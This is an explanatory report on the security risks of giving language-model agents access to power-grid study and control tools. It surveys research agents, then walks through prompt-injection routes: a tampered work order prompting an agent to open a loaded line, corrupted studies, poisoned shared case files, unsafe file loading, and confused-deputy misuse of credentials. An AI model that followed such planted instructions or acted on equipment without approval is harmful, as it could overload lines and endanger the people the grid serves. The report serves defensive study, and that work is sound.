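# Security risks of connecting language-model agents to power-grid simulation and control tools

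## What do grid operators' tools do, and what does a language model add?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task by choosing other software to run and reading its output. Power engineers have begun to connect such agents to the software they use. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) dates the growth of this research from 2023 and lists uses ranging from forecasting wind power to scheduling generators. Some agents only run studies, while others propose or send commands, at least in simulation.

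The security problem arises because a language model works on text, and control rooms and planning offices take in a great deal of text written by outsiders, such as equipment manuals, work orders and fault tickets. If an agent that can act on equipment reads text from a stranger, the stranger may be able to affect the equipment through the agent. Most of the evidence about this risk comes from simulations and preprints from 2025 and 2026.

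### Buses, branches and limits

Engineers model a grid as a network of buses connected by branches. A bus is usually a set of conductors in a substation, and a branch is a line or transformer that joins two buses. Generators feed power in at some buses, and customers, collectively called "load", draw it out at others. Every branch has a rating, the largest flow it can carry without damage, which planners often state in megawatts (MW). Operators influence the flows largely through setpoints, the target values they send to devices, such as a generator's power output or voltage.

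Electricity is hard to manage because it is expensive to store in bulk and cannot be steered along a chosen path. *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explains that power spreads over every available path from generators to loads, and that generators must produce it at the instant of use. When generation falls short of load, the frequency of the whole system drops below its normal value, which is 60 cycles per second in North America. If the frequency falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. Relays, automatic switches that monitor current and voltage, disconnect a line within moments of a fault.

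Equipment fails without warning, so operators keep a margin. Under the N-1 criterion, the loss of any single element, such as a line or generator, must leave the rest of the grid within its limits. The criterion applies at all times, including just after a failure. According to FERC, operators then have at most 30 minutes to make the system able to withstand the next-worst single loss again.

### From measurements to commands

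Operators monitor and control the grid through software and networks called the control system. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes its two layers in US control rooms. The first, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects measurements from field equipment and sends it commands. The second, the energy management system, adds analysis programs.

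Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. Some are noisy or contradict each other, and others never arrive, so a program called the state estimator looks for the set of voltages and flows that best fits the data. Operators use the result, the state estimate, as their working picture of the grid. A second program, contingency analysis, starts from this estimate and simulates the loss of one element at a time, recalculating the flows and flagging any branch that would exceed its rating. US rules require such an assessment every 30 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run it every five minutes. A single run for the western interconnection can include more than 9,000 cases.

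Experienced operators also do rough versions of this in their heads. In one example on a synthetic training grid, two parallel lines each carry 70 percent of their limit. An operator who imagines losing one line adds the loads and expects the other to carry 140 percent of its limit, a 40 percent overload. The program calculates a similar overload of 34.8 percent.

If the analysis finds a problem, the operator first tries the free remedies: switching equipment that supports voltage, adjusting generators' voltage setpoints, or taking a line in or out of service. Changing how much each generator produces (redispatch) costs money, and operators cut off customers (load shedding) only in emergencies. People still carry out most of these actions, often by talking to field crews and other control centers. Machine learning was still little used in this setting by 2024. Anderson and colleagues found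 that few, if any, learning-based tools for contingency analysis had reached utility control rooms, partly because the grid's layout keeps changing, which makes valid training data hard to produce.

Planning software runs calculations and doesn't control equipment. MATPOWER, a widely used toolbox for grid studies, works on a case file, which is a structured list of buses, lines and generators with their parameters (Wang, Yang and Zhu, *Agentic Application in Power Grid Static Analysis*, 2026). If an engineer deletes a line from the case file, the real line stays in service, whereas a SCADA command to disconnect that line opens a circuit breaker.

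The network twin falls between these two kinds of software. It is a computer model that engineers keep close to the grid's present state so that they can test an action before taking it on the real grid. Control rooms have long had something similar. When operators have time, they save a snapshot of the live grid, load it into an offline study tool and test their plan on the copy. The copy doesn't control any equipment, but people act on its results, so an error in a calculation-only tool can still affect the grid.

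### Power flow in a three-bus network

All these tools rest on the power-flow calculation, which finds the voltages and line flows for a given network and pattern of generation and load. The full equations for alternating current are nonlinear, and software solves them by repeated approximation. For speed, engineers often use a linear version, the DC approximation. Its equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit, hence the name, but the grid it models still runs on alternating current.

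The approximation treats every voltage as if it were at its nominal level and ignores losses. What remains is one number per bus, the voltage angle θ, which measures how far the alternating wave at that bus runs ahead of the wave at a reference bus. Power flows from larger angles to smaller ones. On a line from bus i to bus j with reactance x (its opposition to alternating current), the flow is

f = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

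and at every bus the power going in must equal the power going out. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, a proposal for checking agents' grid commands before release, gives the same two rules in matrix form: f = BAθ and p = AᵀBAθ. Here p lists the net power that enters at each bus, f lists the branch flows, A records which buses each branch joins, and B holds the value 1/x for each branch.

In a small example, three identical lines, each rated at 120 MW, connect three buses in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 produces 150 MW, a load at bus 3 consumes 150 MW, and bus 2 has neither. Bus 3 is the reference, so θ₃ = 0.

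Bus 2 neither adds nor removes power, so all the power arriving from bus 1 must flow on to bus 3. That gives (θ₁ − θ₂)/x = θ₂/x, so θ₂ = θ₁/2. The two flows out of bus 1 must add up to 150 MW, so θ₁/x + (θ₁ − θ₂)/x = 1.5 × θ₁/x = 150, which gives θ₁/x = 100.

| Line | Flow | Rating | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (direct) | 100 MW | 120 MW | 83% |
| 1–2 | 50 MW | 120 MW | 42% |
| 2–3 | 50 MW | 120 MW | 42% |

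The path through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power. The operator did not choose this split and has no control for changing it. The network can deliver only 180 MW, even though its two paths are rated at 120 MW each, because the direct line carries two thirds of the power and reaches its rating at that load. With a load of 150 MW, all three flows are within limits. This does not establish whether the network is N-1 secure, because losing any line would redistribute the power.

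The result is only as accurate as the data used to calculate it. Suppose the case file lists the direct line with twice its true reactance. Both paths then have the same reactance in the calculation, which returns 75 MW on each, while the real line still carries 100 MW.

The DC approximation also deliberately omits voltage magnitudes and reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing net work, and on which voltage depends. A network can therefore pass every check on megawatt flows while its voltage is close to collapse. Neither the DC approximation nor the full alternating-current power flow models dynamics, meaning the swings in the seconds after a disturbance, because both describe only a steady state. Anderson and colleagues note that control-room contingency analysis assumes a stable passage from the old state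 to the new one, although the loss of a large generator can start oscillations that disconnect further units.

### The agent's loop

An agent uses these programs through tool calls, which are structured requests with named parameters that the language model writes and ordinary software executes. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes another call or a final answer.

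Rojas and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about N-1 security, whether the system can survive the loss of a certain line. The agent first requests the network's current layout and operating point. It then runs a power-flow solver with the line removed and checks the resulting voltages and flows. If any of them violates a limit, the agent may call an optimization program to look for a remedy. Each call depends on the previous result, and nobody fixes the number of steps in advance.

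The solver is needed because language models are unreliable at arithmetic. In one demonstration, Rojas and colleagues gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, a textbook exercise on three loads in parallel. It got three of the four quantities right but reported a reactive power of 100 var, when its other answers implied about 155 var. Newer models may well avoid that error. The harder problem is that the wrong figure was presented in the same format and just as confidently as the right ones, so a reader could catch it only by redoing the calculation. The tutorial's remedy is a rule that agents report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed a check.

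Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters it accepts. In Rafy's prototype, a redispatch command needs a generator and a value in megawatts, and a load-shedding command needs a bus and a fraction. Software can check a call against the schema before running it, and reject a call that names an unknown generator or gives a word instead of a number.

Developers once had to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for that connection, which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, as McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, recounts. It works in a few steps:

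- The program that hosts the model asks a server which tools it offers.
- The server returns a list with a name, a description and an input schema for each tool, and the host places these in the model's input.
- The model selects a tool and fills in the parameters.
- The host sends the call, the server executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input.

The Model Context Protocol has spread quickly. The project's own release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, across all industries. The example tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) looks up the weather and has one required field, a location. A tool that opens a circuit breaker could have the same form.

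Safety depends on what developers build around the protocol. Under the specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own judgment. Servers must validate inputs and control access. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human who can refuse a call always be present. Even if a server checks that a number is within an allowed range, the number may still be wrong for the grid at that moment.

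Rojas and colleagues distinguish read tools, which retrieve or compute information, from write tools, which change something outside the model by sending a control command, updating a schedule or submitting a market bid. They want write tools to have safeguards such as simulation, rule checks and human approval. A power-flow study counts as a read tool and a setpoint command as a write tool, but an agent calls both in the same way.

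### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as an instruction. Models are vulnerable to it because they receive the developer's standing instructions, the operator's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The model calculates a probability for each next token from everything before it. Training makes models give more weight to some parts of the sequence than to others, but nothing in the calculation itself prevents the model from following a sentence in a retrieved document as a command. Rafy therefore regards the separation of data from instructions as unresolved.

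In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model and tries to get it to ignore its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the conversation and plants text in something the agent will later read. The operator who set the task may never see that text. Rafy lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and notes on alarms as possible carriers in a control center. Indirect injection is the greater worry on a grid because few outsiders can type into a control-room assistant, but many people can write a document that ends up in its files.

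### A wrong answer in the right format

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Wang and colleagues built one that turns plain-language requests into MATPOWER scripts, runs them and rewrites any that fail. A second language model compares the finished script with the request. Without that check, most scripts still ran, but the system's accuracy score fell from 82.38 to 51.42 percent, which shows that running without an error message is weak evidence that a script is correct. Wang and colleagues report that about 31 percent of the code ran but did not do what the user intended. That figure is a rough indication at best, because it looks like the difference between the two scores rather than a count of scripts, and the test had only ten tasks.

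In planning software, such a script produces a bad study, which an engineer may still catch. With a write tool, the same kind of mistake is sent to equipment. In Rafy's prototype, the command to open a branch has one field, the branch's identifier. A call to open line 1–3 on the triangular network would pass every format check, because the tool exists, the field is filled in and the line is on the list. The schema doesn't account for the 100 MW the line is carrying.

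## Which grid tools can language-model agents operate today?

Language-model agents can already run much of the software that engineers use to study grids, including a commercial planning program. The research systems described here all work on computer models, so a mistake stays inside a simulation unless a person acts on the result. An agent's authority depends on the tools its developers connect to it. From least to most authority, an agent may:

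- read data, such as a bus's voltage limits or a page of an operating guide
- run a solver on a grid model
- edit the grid model, for example by removing a line
- write and execute its own code
- recommend an action to an operator
- act after a person approves
- act directly on equipment

The order is approximate. An agent that writes code for a planning study can't open a real breaker, but it can do more on its own computer than an agent that recommends switching actions from a fixed list.

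### Seven research systems

Most published agents supply the inputs to ready-made tools. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that simulates outages and calculates optimal power flow, the cheapest pattern of generation that respects the network's limits. *X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) presents a system that also runs short-circuit studies, plots networks and searches documents. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) offers 36 tools in 11 categories over the Model Context Protocol for distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that deliver power to customers. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) gives the model only three tools, which read files, write the solver's input and run the solver.

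Two other agents write programs. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes Python, and the agent of Wang and colleagues writes MATLAB scripts for MATPOWER. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to grid control. It chooses switching, battery and load-reduction actions to bring a grid back within its limits, and carries them out on a copy of the grid model.

All seven use public test networks. The IEEE and CIGRE cases are standard benchmarks, and the 2,000-bus Texas grid is synthetic.

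| System | Solver | Test networks | What the model can change | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind, by Jin and colleagues | pandapower | IEEE cases, 14 to 300 buses | Loads, lines in service | Convergence, power balance, operating limits |
| X-GridAgent, by Wen and Chen | pandapower | IEEE 39-, 118- and 300-bus cases, Texas grid | Loads, voltage limits, lines | A language model judges whether each task is complete |
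| Grid-Orch, by Liu and colleagues | OpenDSS | IEEE 13- and 123-bus feeders | Load profiles, voltage-control equipment | Schema checks, no free-form code |
| VeraGrid-Agent, by Tripathi and colleagues | VeraGrid | One 8-bus feeder | The solver's whole input file | Separate workspace, cap on the number of steps |
| PFAgent, by She and colleagues | ANDES | IEEE cases | Whatever its script edits | Syntax and case checks, isolated execution |
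| MATPOWER agent, by Wang and colleagues | MATPOWER | Standard cases, including 9 to 57 buses | Whatever its script edits | Pre-check, error feedback, second language model |
| Grid-Agent, by Zhang and colleagues | Power-flow solver | IEEE 30- and 69-bus cases, CIGRE medium-voltage network | Switches, batteries, load reduction | New power flow after each plan, with rollback |

The Model Context Protocol is more common among these systems than the literature suggests. Liu and colleagues list X-GridAgent as having a custom interface, but Wen and Chen describe it as using eight servers built on the protocol. The MATPOWER agent also runs as such a server. To connect a model to other programs, engineers can start with PowerMCP, an open-source collection of servers for PowerWorld, OpenDSS, PSS/E, pandapower, PyPSA and other power-system software. A user can therefore give an agent more authority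 by installing another server, without changing the model.

### One request, from sentence to answer

Wen and Chen trace a request through X-GridAgent. A user asks for a power flow on the IEEE 118-bus grid, the three most heavily loaded lines, and a check for limit violations if each of those lines fails. The system then works as follows:

1. The language model, GPT-5, splits the sentence into three tasks and assigns each to a server. The PowerFlow server will solve the grid as it stands, the Retrieval server will find the three lines, and the Contingency server will simulate their loss.
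2. The PowerFlow server runs pandapower, which produces tables of results for buses, lines, loads and generators.
3. For the Retrieval task, the model picks the table and column that hold the line loadings. Ordinary code sorts the rows, and a search program returns lines 6, 7 and 34.
4. For the Contingency task, the model calls a function named NetInit to load the grid. It then calls run_contingency three times, with a different line number each time, and finally NetSave to store the results.
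5. After each call, the model compares the results so far with the task. It reports that something is missing until the third outage study has finished, and then writes a summary.

Wen and Chen tested a version of this request with five lines instead of three. Losing line 6 or line 7 would leave bus 37 at 0.939 of its nominal voltage, just under the 0.94 limit. Losing line 34, 90 or 128 would cause no violation.

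Pandapower calculated the voltages, but the model chose which column to search, copied the line numbers into the calls and decided when the work was complete. If the Retrieval task had returned the wrong three lines, pandapower would have produced correct results for the wrong outages. The completeness check would probably have missed the error, because the number of outage studies would still have matched the three requested.

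### What the model can change

Some edits change the limits used to check later results. In another test, X-GridAgent looked up the normal voltage limits for 138-kilovolt buses in a public operating guide from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. It converted them to 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal voltage, applied them to every bus in the IEEE 118-bus model, and ran an optimal power flow. The user had asked for this and the guide was genuine, but the agent had used text from a document to change which voltages count as violations.

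An agent's edits to a grid model can also remain after the question that prompted them. The agent from She and colleagues keeps earlier changes to the case unless the user overrides them, and Grid-Orch keeps one simulated circuit in memory across tool calls. Engineers want this when they build a scenario step by step, but a forgotten edit can spoil the next study. In one of Wen and Chen's requests, the second scenario has a line out of service and the third has all loads doubled. If the agent doesn't restore the line before doubling the loads, the solver returns accurate results for a grid the user may not have meant.

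Liu and colleagues try to limit such errors by giving the model a fixed set of tools. Nine of Grid-Orch's tools read or change voltage-control equipment (capacitors, reactors and voltage regulators). For common multi-step studies, the model only selects a "skill", a written procedure that calls the tools in a set order, because a model left to arrange the steps might skip one. Server software also checks each call against its schema and restricts which files the agent can load. In one demonstration, the agent adds 2 MW of solar power at a bus, but none of the 11 published tool categories obviously includes a tool for adding a generator. This gap in the documentation matters because Liu and colleagues rely on the fixed set of tools to confine the model.

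Letting a model write code gives it more freedom. A system by She and colleagues checks each script's syntax, confirms that it loads the right case and refers to devices that exist, and then runs it in an isolated environment. For some requests it recognizes, the system skips the language model and fills in a prepared script. Wang and colleagues' agent corrects misspelled option names before a script runs. A second language model then grades any mismatch between the script and the request as critical, which forces a rewrite, or minor, which lets the script pass with a warning. Another agent can call this system as a single tool. The outer agent's schema then covers only the request, and the scripts written within the system remain open-ended.

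In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory connected agents to PSS®E, a commercial program from Siemens, for power-flow studies and dynamic simulations. The agents completed representative tasks on public data. They could also run Python and commands on the local computer. In such a setup, the permissions of the computer account limit what an agent can do, rather than the list of grid tools.

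Some agents can change their own standing instructions. PFAgent turns verified failures and user feedback into new rules, which it adds to the model's input in all later sessions. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, also let their agents learn from use, but a person must approve any change that would affect other people before it takes effect. This seems safer for regulated work, because one engineer's mistaken correction could otherwise alter a colleague's study.

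### Recommending and acting

Grid-Agent uses a language model to plan control actions for a power grid. The planner receives the grid's layout, the current violations and the permitted actions, with instructions to prefer switching, then batteries, then load reduction. Software turns the plan into solver calls on a copy of the grid model, recalculates the voltages and flows, and reverts the plan if it doesn't help. Grid-Agent then outputs the changed grid model and an explanation for a human reader. No person approves the individual actions because they change only the copy.

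This amounts to a recommendation on the scale of authority. Some of Grid-Agent's actions would not suit a control room. For instance, it can add a battery at a chosen bus, but an operator in an emergency can only dispatch batteries that are already installed. Zhang and colleagues call the system an exploration, not a production-ready product, but their conclusion describes it as "suitable for critical infrastructure applications". Tests on three small networks do not support the stronger claim.

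Human approval appears more clearly in planning. Huang and colleagues' system analyzes applications to connect power plants or large loads to the grid. It pauses at decision points, where named people must sign off. They authorize a connection or a set of network works, which is a slower decision than releasing a setpoint.

The most explicit claim that agents can act directly on the grid comes from a vendor, EnergyAtIt, which advertises 45 tools that translate agents' calls into grid protocols. The protocols include DNP3 and Modbus, which control systems use to exchange measurements and commands with field devices. The claim appears in a short directory listing that gives the number of protocols as eight but names only six. Such a connection is technically plausible, but the listing contains no evidence that a utility uses it.

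### Why solvers do the arithmetic

GPT-4o made a mistake on a textbook exercise with three loads. Optimal power flow is much harder because software must search among many possible settings as well as solve the grid's equations. Tripathi and colleagues tested seven models on 150 multiple-choice questions about a small feeder. The models answered 41 to 49 percent correctly without a solver and 97 to 100 percent with one.

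A solver also leaves a record that an engineer can check. GridMind stores each result with the time and details of the call that produced it, and every number in its answer should match a stored field. Grid-Orch shows the raw solver output beside the model's reply. Liu and colleagues found that Grid-Orch's results matched those from ordinary OpenDSS scripts. This suggests that the solver's numbers reach the user correctly, but it is little evidence that the agent chose the right study, since both methods run the same solver on the same circuit.

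In Tripathi and colleagues' test, the seven models still gave eight wrong answers in total when they had the solver. In one case, the model never called it. In the other seven cases, the solver ran correctly but the model misused its output, for example by calculating a line's losses from the power at only one end.

Huang and colleagues point out that an agent may get a correct number from memory, a lucky guess or a study of the wrong grid state. They therefore replay the agent's tool calls and give a full pass only if the agent ran the required study on the required grid. This is a better test than grading only the final number, because an engineer who must defend a decision needs to know which network the agent studied.

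GridMind's solver calculates the overloads and low voltages that follow each outage, but the language model decides which outages are most critical. A user could trace every figure in that ranking to the solver and still disagree with the order. GridMind also rejects a solution if power fails to balance to within a ten-thousandth of the grid model's base power. After a rejection, it may adjust the solver's tolerances, try another algorithm or ask the user for clarification. Loosening a tolerance may allow the calculation to finish without making the result more accurate.

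*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes AgentiGrid, a research platform that uses a language model as the optimizer for problems that are hard to state formally. The model works toward a solution through repeated simulations, and preliminary tests used a 200-bus case. Simulating a proposal can confirm that it stays within limits, but not that it is the cheapest option. Huang and colleagues found that network upgrades cost 33 to 67 percent less on average when their agent called an optimization program than when it designed the upgrades alone. This was a company's test of its own product, but it suggests that when a problem can be stated formally, a solver should handle the search as well as the arithmetic.

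### What laboratories and grid operators run

The most advanced publicly known work is at US national laboratories. AZoM reports that PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services to develop AI tools for grid operators and test them in the laboratory's operations center. The tools combine language models and other machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics. They are meant to sort information for people responding to wildfires, storms and attacks. The partners describe the tools as decision support and do not mention live control.

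One argument for that project is speed, because a data center can change its demand sharply within tens of milliseconds. Language-model agents can't react that fast. Tripathi and colleagues' agents took 17 to 27 seconds per question on average, and the fastest model in Grid-Agent needed almost six seconds to resolve a set of violations. They might help an operator decide what to do after such a change, but faster automatic equipment has to handle the change when it happens.

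NREL's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* presents eGridGPT, a language model that the US renewable-energy laboratory designed to run on a control room's own computers and guide operators. Argonne National Laboratory, in 01net's *Argonne's GridMind*, calls its prototype a "reasoning co-pilot" and a step toward a future control room. Both sources describe what the tools are for, but neither establishes that a utility relies on them.

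European transmission operators and regional coordination centers regularly use PowSyBl, an open framework for grid calculations that the French transmission operator RTE helped develop. They use it to calculate cross-border capacity and check security, according to *PowSyBl* (2025) by LF Energy, an open-source foundation. A newer server, pypowsybl-mcp, lets agents call the same framework, and its developers scheduled a demonstration of grid modelling and simulation for September 2026 at an LF Energy conference (LF Energy, 2026). Operators' use of PowSyBl therefore doesn't show that they have put agents into service.

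Another European project, AINETUS, is closer to live operations. It uses SCADA data to find and manage congestion under human supervision, and its developers have worked on moving it from simulation to real conditions, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. But it relies mainly on machine-learning methods other than language models, so it doesn't show that a language-model agent can do the same work.

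*A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (2025) is a set of slides from a guest speaker at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. One slide includes the remark that industry typically lags academics. The talk is not evidence that ERCOT itself is testing an agent.

These public sources indicate that language-model agents can operate real engineering software and that laboratories are preparing them to advise control-room staff. None of the sources shows an agent sending live setpoints to a utility's equipment, but they do not cover every operator, and a utility could run a private trial without announcing it.

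## How can text become a command to the grid?

A sentence in a work order can open a circuit breaker only if an agent turns it into a tool call, software with the right permissions runs the call, and the control system passes the command to the breaker. Engineers have a chance to stop it at each step.

This section covers attacks in which an outsider tries to misdirect a legitimate operator's or engineer's agent through something it reads. Attackers can also use agents of their own. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a study of safety checks for agents on local grids, cites earlier work in which such agents planned coordinated attacks on an industrial testbed. A utility needs other defences against these attacks, because the attacker chooses the model and its tools, and redesigning the utility's own agent can't reduce the danger.

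### From a work order to a breaker

Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that instructs an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. On the triangular three-bus network, with its 150 MW load, that line could be line 1–3, which carries 100 MW.

The work order itself carries no authority over equipment. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, tested language-model agents as the operators of a simulated nuclear plant, and sorted the sources of hostile text into four channels:

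- outsiders who send regulatory notices, public inquiries or work requests
- people who pose as managers or maintenance staff
- vendor advisories and drafts of revised procedures
- the output of another agent that the attacker has compromised

In one simulation, software checks the signature on each message against a list of approved signatures for its channel. This can stop a forged vendor notice, but it won't stop a harmful sentence in a notice the vendor really sent, for instance after someone broke into the vendor's systems.

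Grid measurements often arrive with a name or comment attached to the number. The state estimator uses only the number, but a language model may also read that text, so hostile text there could influence the agent even if every reading is correct. Falsified numbers are a different problem because they can corrupt the state estimate without any text.

The work order then enters the model's context alongside the operator's request. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes an "authority mismatch", in which the text influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it.

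Developers can't solve the problem by telling the model to ignore instructions in documents, because some tasks depend on them. A work order consists of instructions, and an agent preparing the day's switching for an operator has to take the line numbers from it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls such jobs context-dependent tasks, citing an agent that must follow a configuration file. A text filter may catch crude attacks, but the one in Rafy's experiment, which looked for visible signs of injection, let through 210 of 421 unsafe commands. Using a more capable model may not solve the problem either, since *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models on general agent tasks, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

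The model then writes a tool call. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can affect which tool the model selects, the values it fills in and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. In the example, the sentence is now a request to open a branch, with the identifier of line 1–3 in the right field. The receiving software can still reject the request if the tool is not on an approved list or the fields are wrong. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) limits its model to two kinds of output, a tool request and a final answer, so the model can start an action only through a tool request.

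Text gains the most authority when software executes the tool call. The tool server usually holds the password or key for the system behind it, and uses that credential regardless of what prompted the request. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists credentials with excessive permissions among the main risks of the Model Context Protocol. The execution step is also the best place for a firm barrier, because the software can enforce rules that the model cannot change.

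Mylonas and colleagues built such a barrier around a network twin of the Greek transmission grid. Any action that changes the system's state, sends a notification or starts an outside process needs a single-use approval token valid for only one user, session, tool and set of parameters. When they removed the barrier, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that should have waited for it. Lee and colleagues used software to determine each action's level of authority from the type of action, the subsystem and the condition of the plant, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading an agent to describe a high-impact action as routine.

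The tool server sends the command to the control system in a protocol such as Modbus, under the identity of a program the utility trusts. The control system can check whether that program is allowed to write to that device, which keeps an agent with credentials for one part of the grid from commanding another. But the protocol message contains a device, a value and a sender, and no information about the document that prompted the command.

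The path ends at the breaker, which opens when it receives a valid command. Protective relays then respond to the resulting currents and voltages. They may disconnect another line to protect it from damage, but they don't reverse the original command, and a second disconnection can worsen conditions on the rest of the grid.

### Four routes to the grid

The work order takes the direct route, which requires a write tool connected to the control system. This is the fastest of the four routes because nobody has to be persuaded. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (2025), the security practitioner veganmosfet showed on a simulated plant that text in an ordinary document could make an assistant change a control value its user hadn't asked it to touch. Most known grid agents lack such a connection to live equipment, so the other routes matter more for them.

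#### A misleading study

On this route, the attacker distorts a study and a person then gives the command. *Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* (Ruan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker altering a question about "real-time load" so that the answer gives historical load. The operator receives an accurate figure, but not the one requested. The paper is an early list of threats and reports no experiments.

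Suppose an operator of the triangular network wants to take line 1–3 out of service for maintenance, and the agent runs the study with an old load of 100 MW when the actual load is 150 MW. At 100 MW, the study correctly finds no overload, because the lines on the path through bus 2 are rated at 120 MW. If the operator goes ahead, both remaining lines would carry 150 MW, 25 percent above their rating.

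In this case the operator gives the command under his own authority, so a check on the agent's permissions would not stop it. Mylonas and colleagues reduce the risk by having ordinary software insert every number in an answer from the solver's or database's results, with its unit, variable and time. An operator who reads the time would see that the load figure is old. Without that software, only 39.2 percent of the same model's answers had numbers that the results supported. Rafy warns that repeated suggestions can create automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it.

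#### A lasting change to a shared model

An edit to a shared case file affects every later study that uses it, whereas a single study affects one decision. If an edit raised the listed ratings of lines 1–2 and 2–3 from 120 to 160 MW, each new study would show that the network can withstand the loss of line 1–3 at a load of 150 MW. The engineers who ran those studies might never have used an agent or seen the text that led to the edit.

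Grid-Orch, by Liu and colleagues, runs one copy of its solver in each server process and queues requests from simultaneous sessions. Unless the software reloads or separates the circuits, one user's edit may still be in place when the next user's study runs. This would spoil a simulation in Grid-Orch, but the same flaw in a utility's planning system could lead to a wrong decision about real equipment.

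Such an edit is also hard to recognize as an attack, because grid records contain honest mistakes and, as Xia notes, a malicious parameter change looks the same as an accidental one. Engineers can limit the damage by giving the agent a private copy of the model and reviewing its changes before they enter the shared file. A history of edits also helps if it records which request led to each edit.

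#### Code on an engineering computer

Agents that write their own programs may be able to bypass the grid tools altogether. The MATPOWER agent of Wang and colleagues runs each request in its own process, so that one stuck simulation doesn't block the others. But a separate process is not in itself a security barrier, because a program running in it can still do whatever the computer account is permitted to do. On an engineer's machine, that may include opening other projects and connecting to company systems.

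Even opening a grid model can run code. Python programs often save data as pickle files, which can execute code when loaded. pandapower's *Save and Load Networks* lists pickle as one way to store a network. *Security and trust boundaries*, from the grid solver lightsim2grid, recommends the solver's own binary format as less risky because loading it never executes code from the file. It adds that "least dangerous" does not mean safe, and advises against loading untrusted data in any format.

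For an agent, opening a case file attached to a ticket may amount to running a program. Liu and colleagues restrict Grid-Orch to files in an approved folder and block links that lead out of it. Because this rule controls where a file comes from, its value depends on who can add files to the folder.

### Why simulation-only tools are safer but not harmless

An agent with no connection to the control system can't send it a direct command. This greatly improves security because the attacker now needs a person or another program to pass the agent's output to the control system, which gives someone who knows the grid time to notice an odd recommendation or run a second study. The other three routes remain open, although each is slower and less certain than a direct command.

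A simulation tool can also leak information. Ruan and colleagues point out that an attacker needs some knowledge of the grid's operating condition to falsify measurements without detection, and that this knowledge used to be hard to get. An assistant that holds operating data for its studies might disclose it to someone who words the request in the right way.

An agent is "simulation-only" only if everything it can use is limited to simulation. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that the Model Context Protocol lets trust pass implicitly between servers when one agent uses several. An engineer might connect an agent to a harmless grid solver and later add one server for email and another for plant controls. Text from the email server could then lead the agent to call the control server.

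### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. In the work-order example, the agent is the deputy. The tool server confirms that the agent is allowed to open breakers, but no one checks whether the work order's author is, because the call doesn't identify the author.

Access control can therefore work as designed and still allow the command. It would stop the attacker if he tried to log in himself, but by working through the agent he can use its credentials without stealing them.

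Ordinary authorization can do little after that point, as an experiment without any language model shows. In *Checking DER Commands Against Grid Context Catches Credentialed Attacks Static Checks Miss*, Blakely (2026) simulated an attacker with a valid credential on two distribution feeders with solar panels and other small energy sources. In four of the nine attack scenarios, the commands came from the expected sender, went to the expected devices and contained values that operators often use. A check that had learned from past traffic which senders, devices and values belong together refused none of these commands.

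Only the timing of these commands was unusual. For example, operators on the simulated feeders often reduced solar output when electricity prices were negative, but the attacker sent the same setting when prices were positive. Blakely added a second check that compared each command with current voltages, prices, demand and sunlight. The check blocked between 56 and 92 percent of the commands in three of the four scenarios, but only 3.9 percent in the fourth, where the changes were mostly small.

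### Why a schema check isn't enough

A schema check is weaker still, for a reason that appears in the release rule of Rafy's proposed safeguard:

G(x, a) = 1[schema(a)] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Here a is the proposed action and x is the grid's present state. The function f̂ predicts the state after the action, and S is the set of states in which all modelled limits hold. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the software releases the command only if both are true.

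The schema condition depends only on the tool call a, while safety also depends on the grid state x. Opening line 1–3 is harmless at a load of 100 MW and overloads two lines at 150 MW, but the tool call is identical. A check based only on the call must accept both or reject both. If it rejects both, operators lose a command they need for ordinary maintenance.

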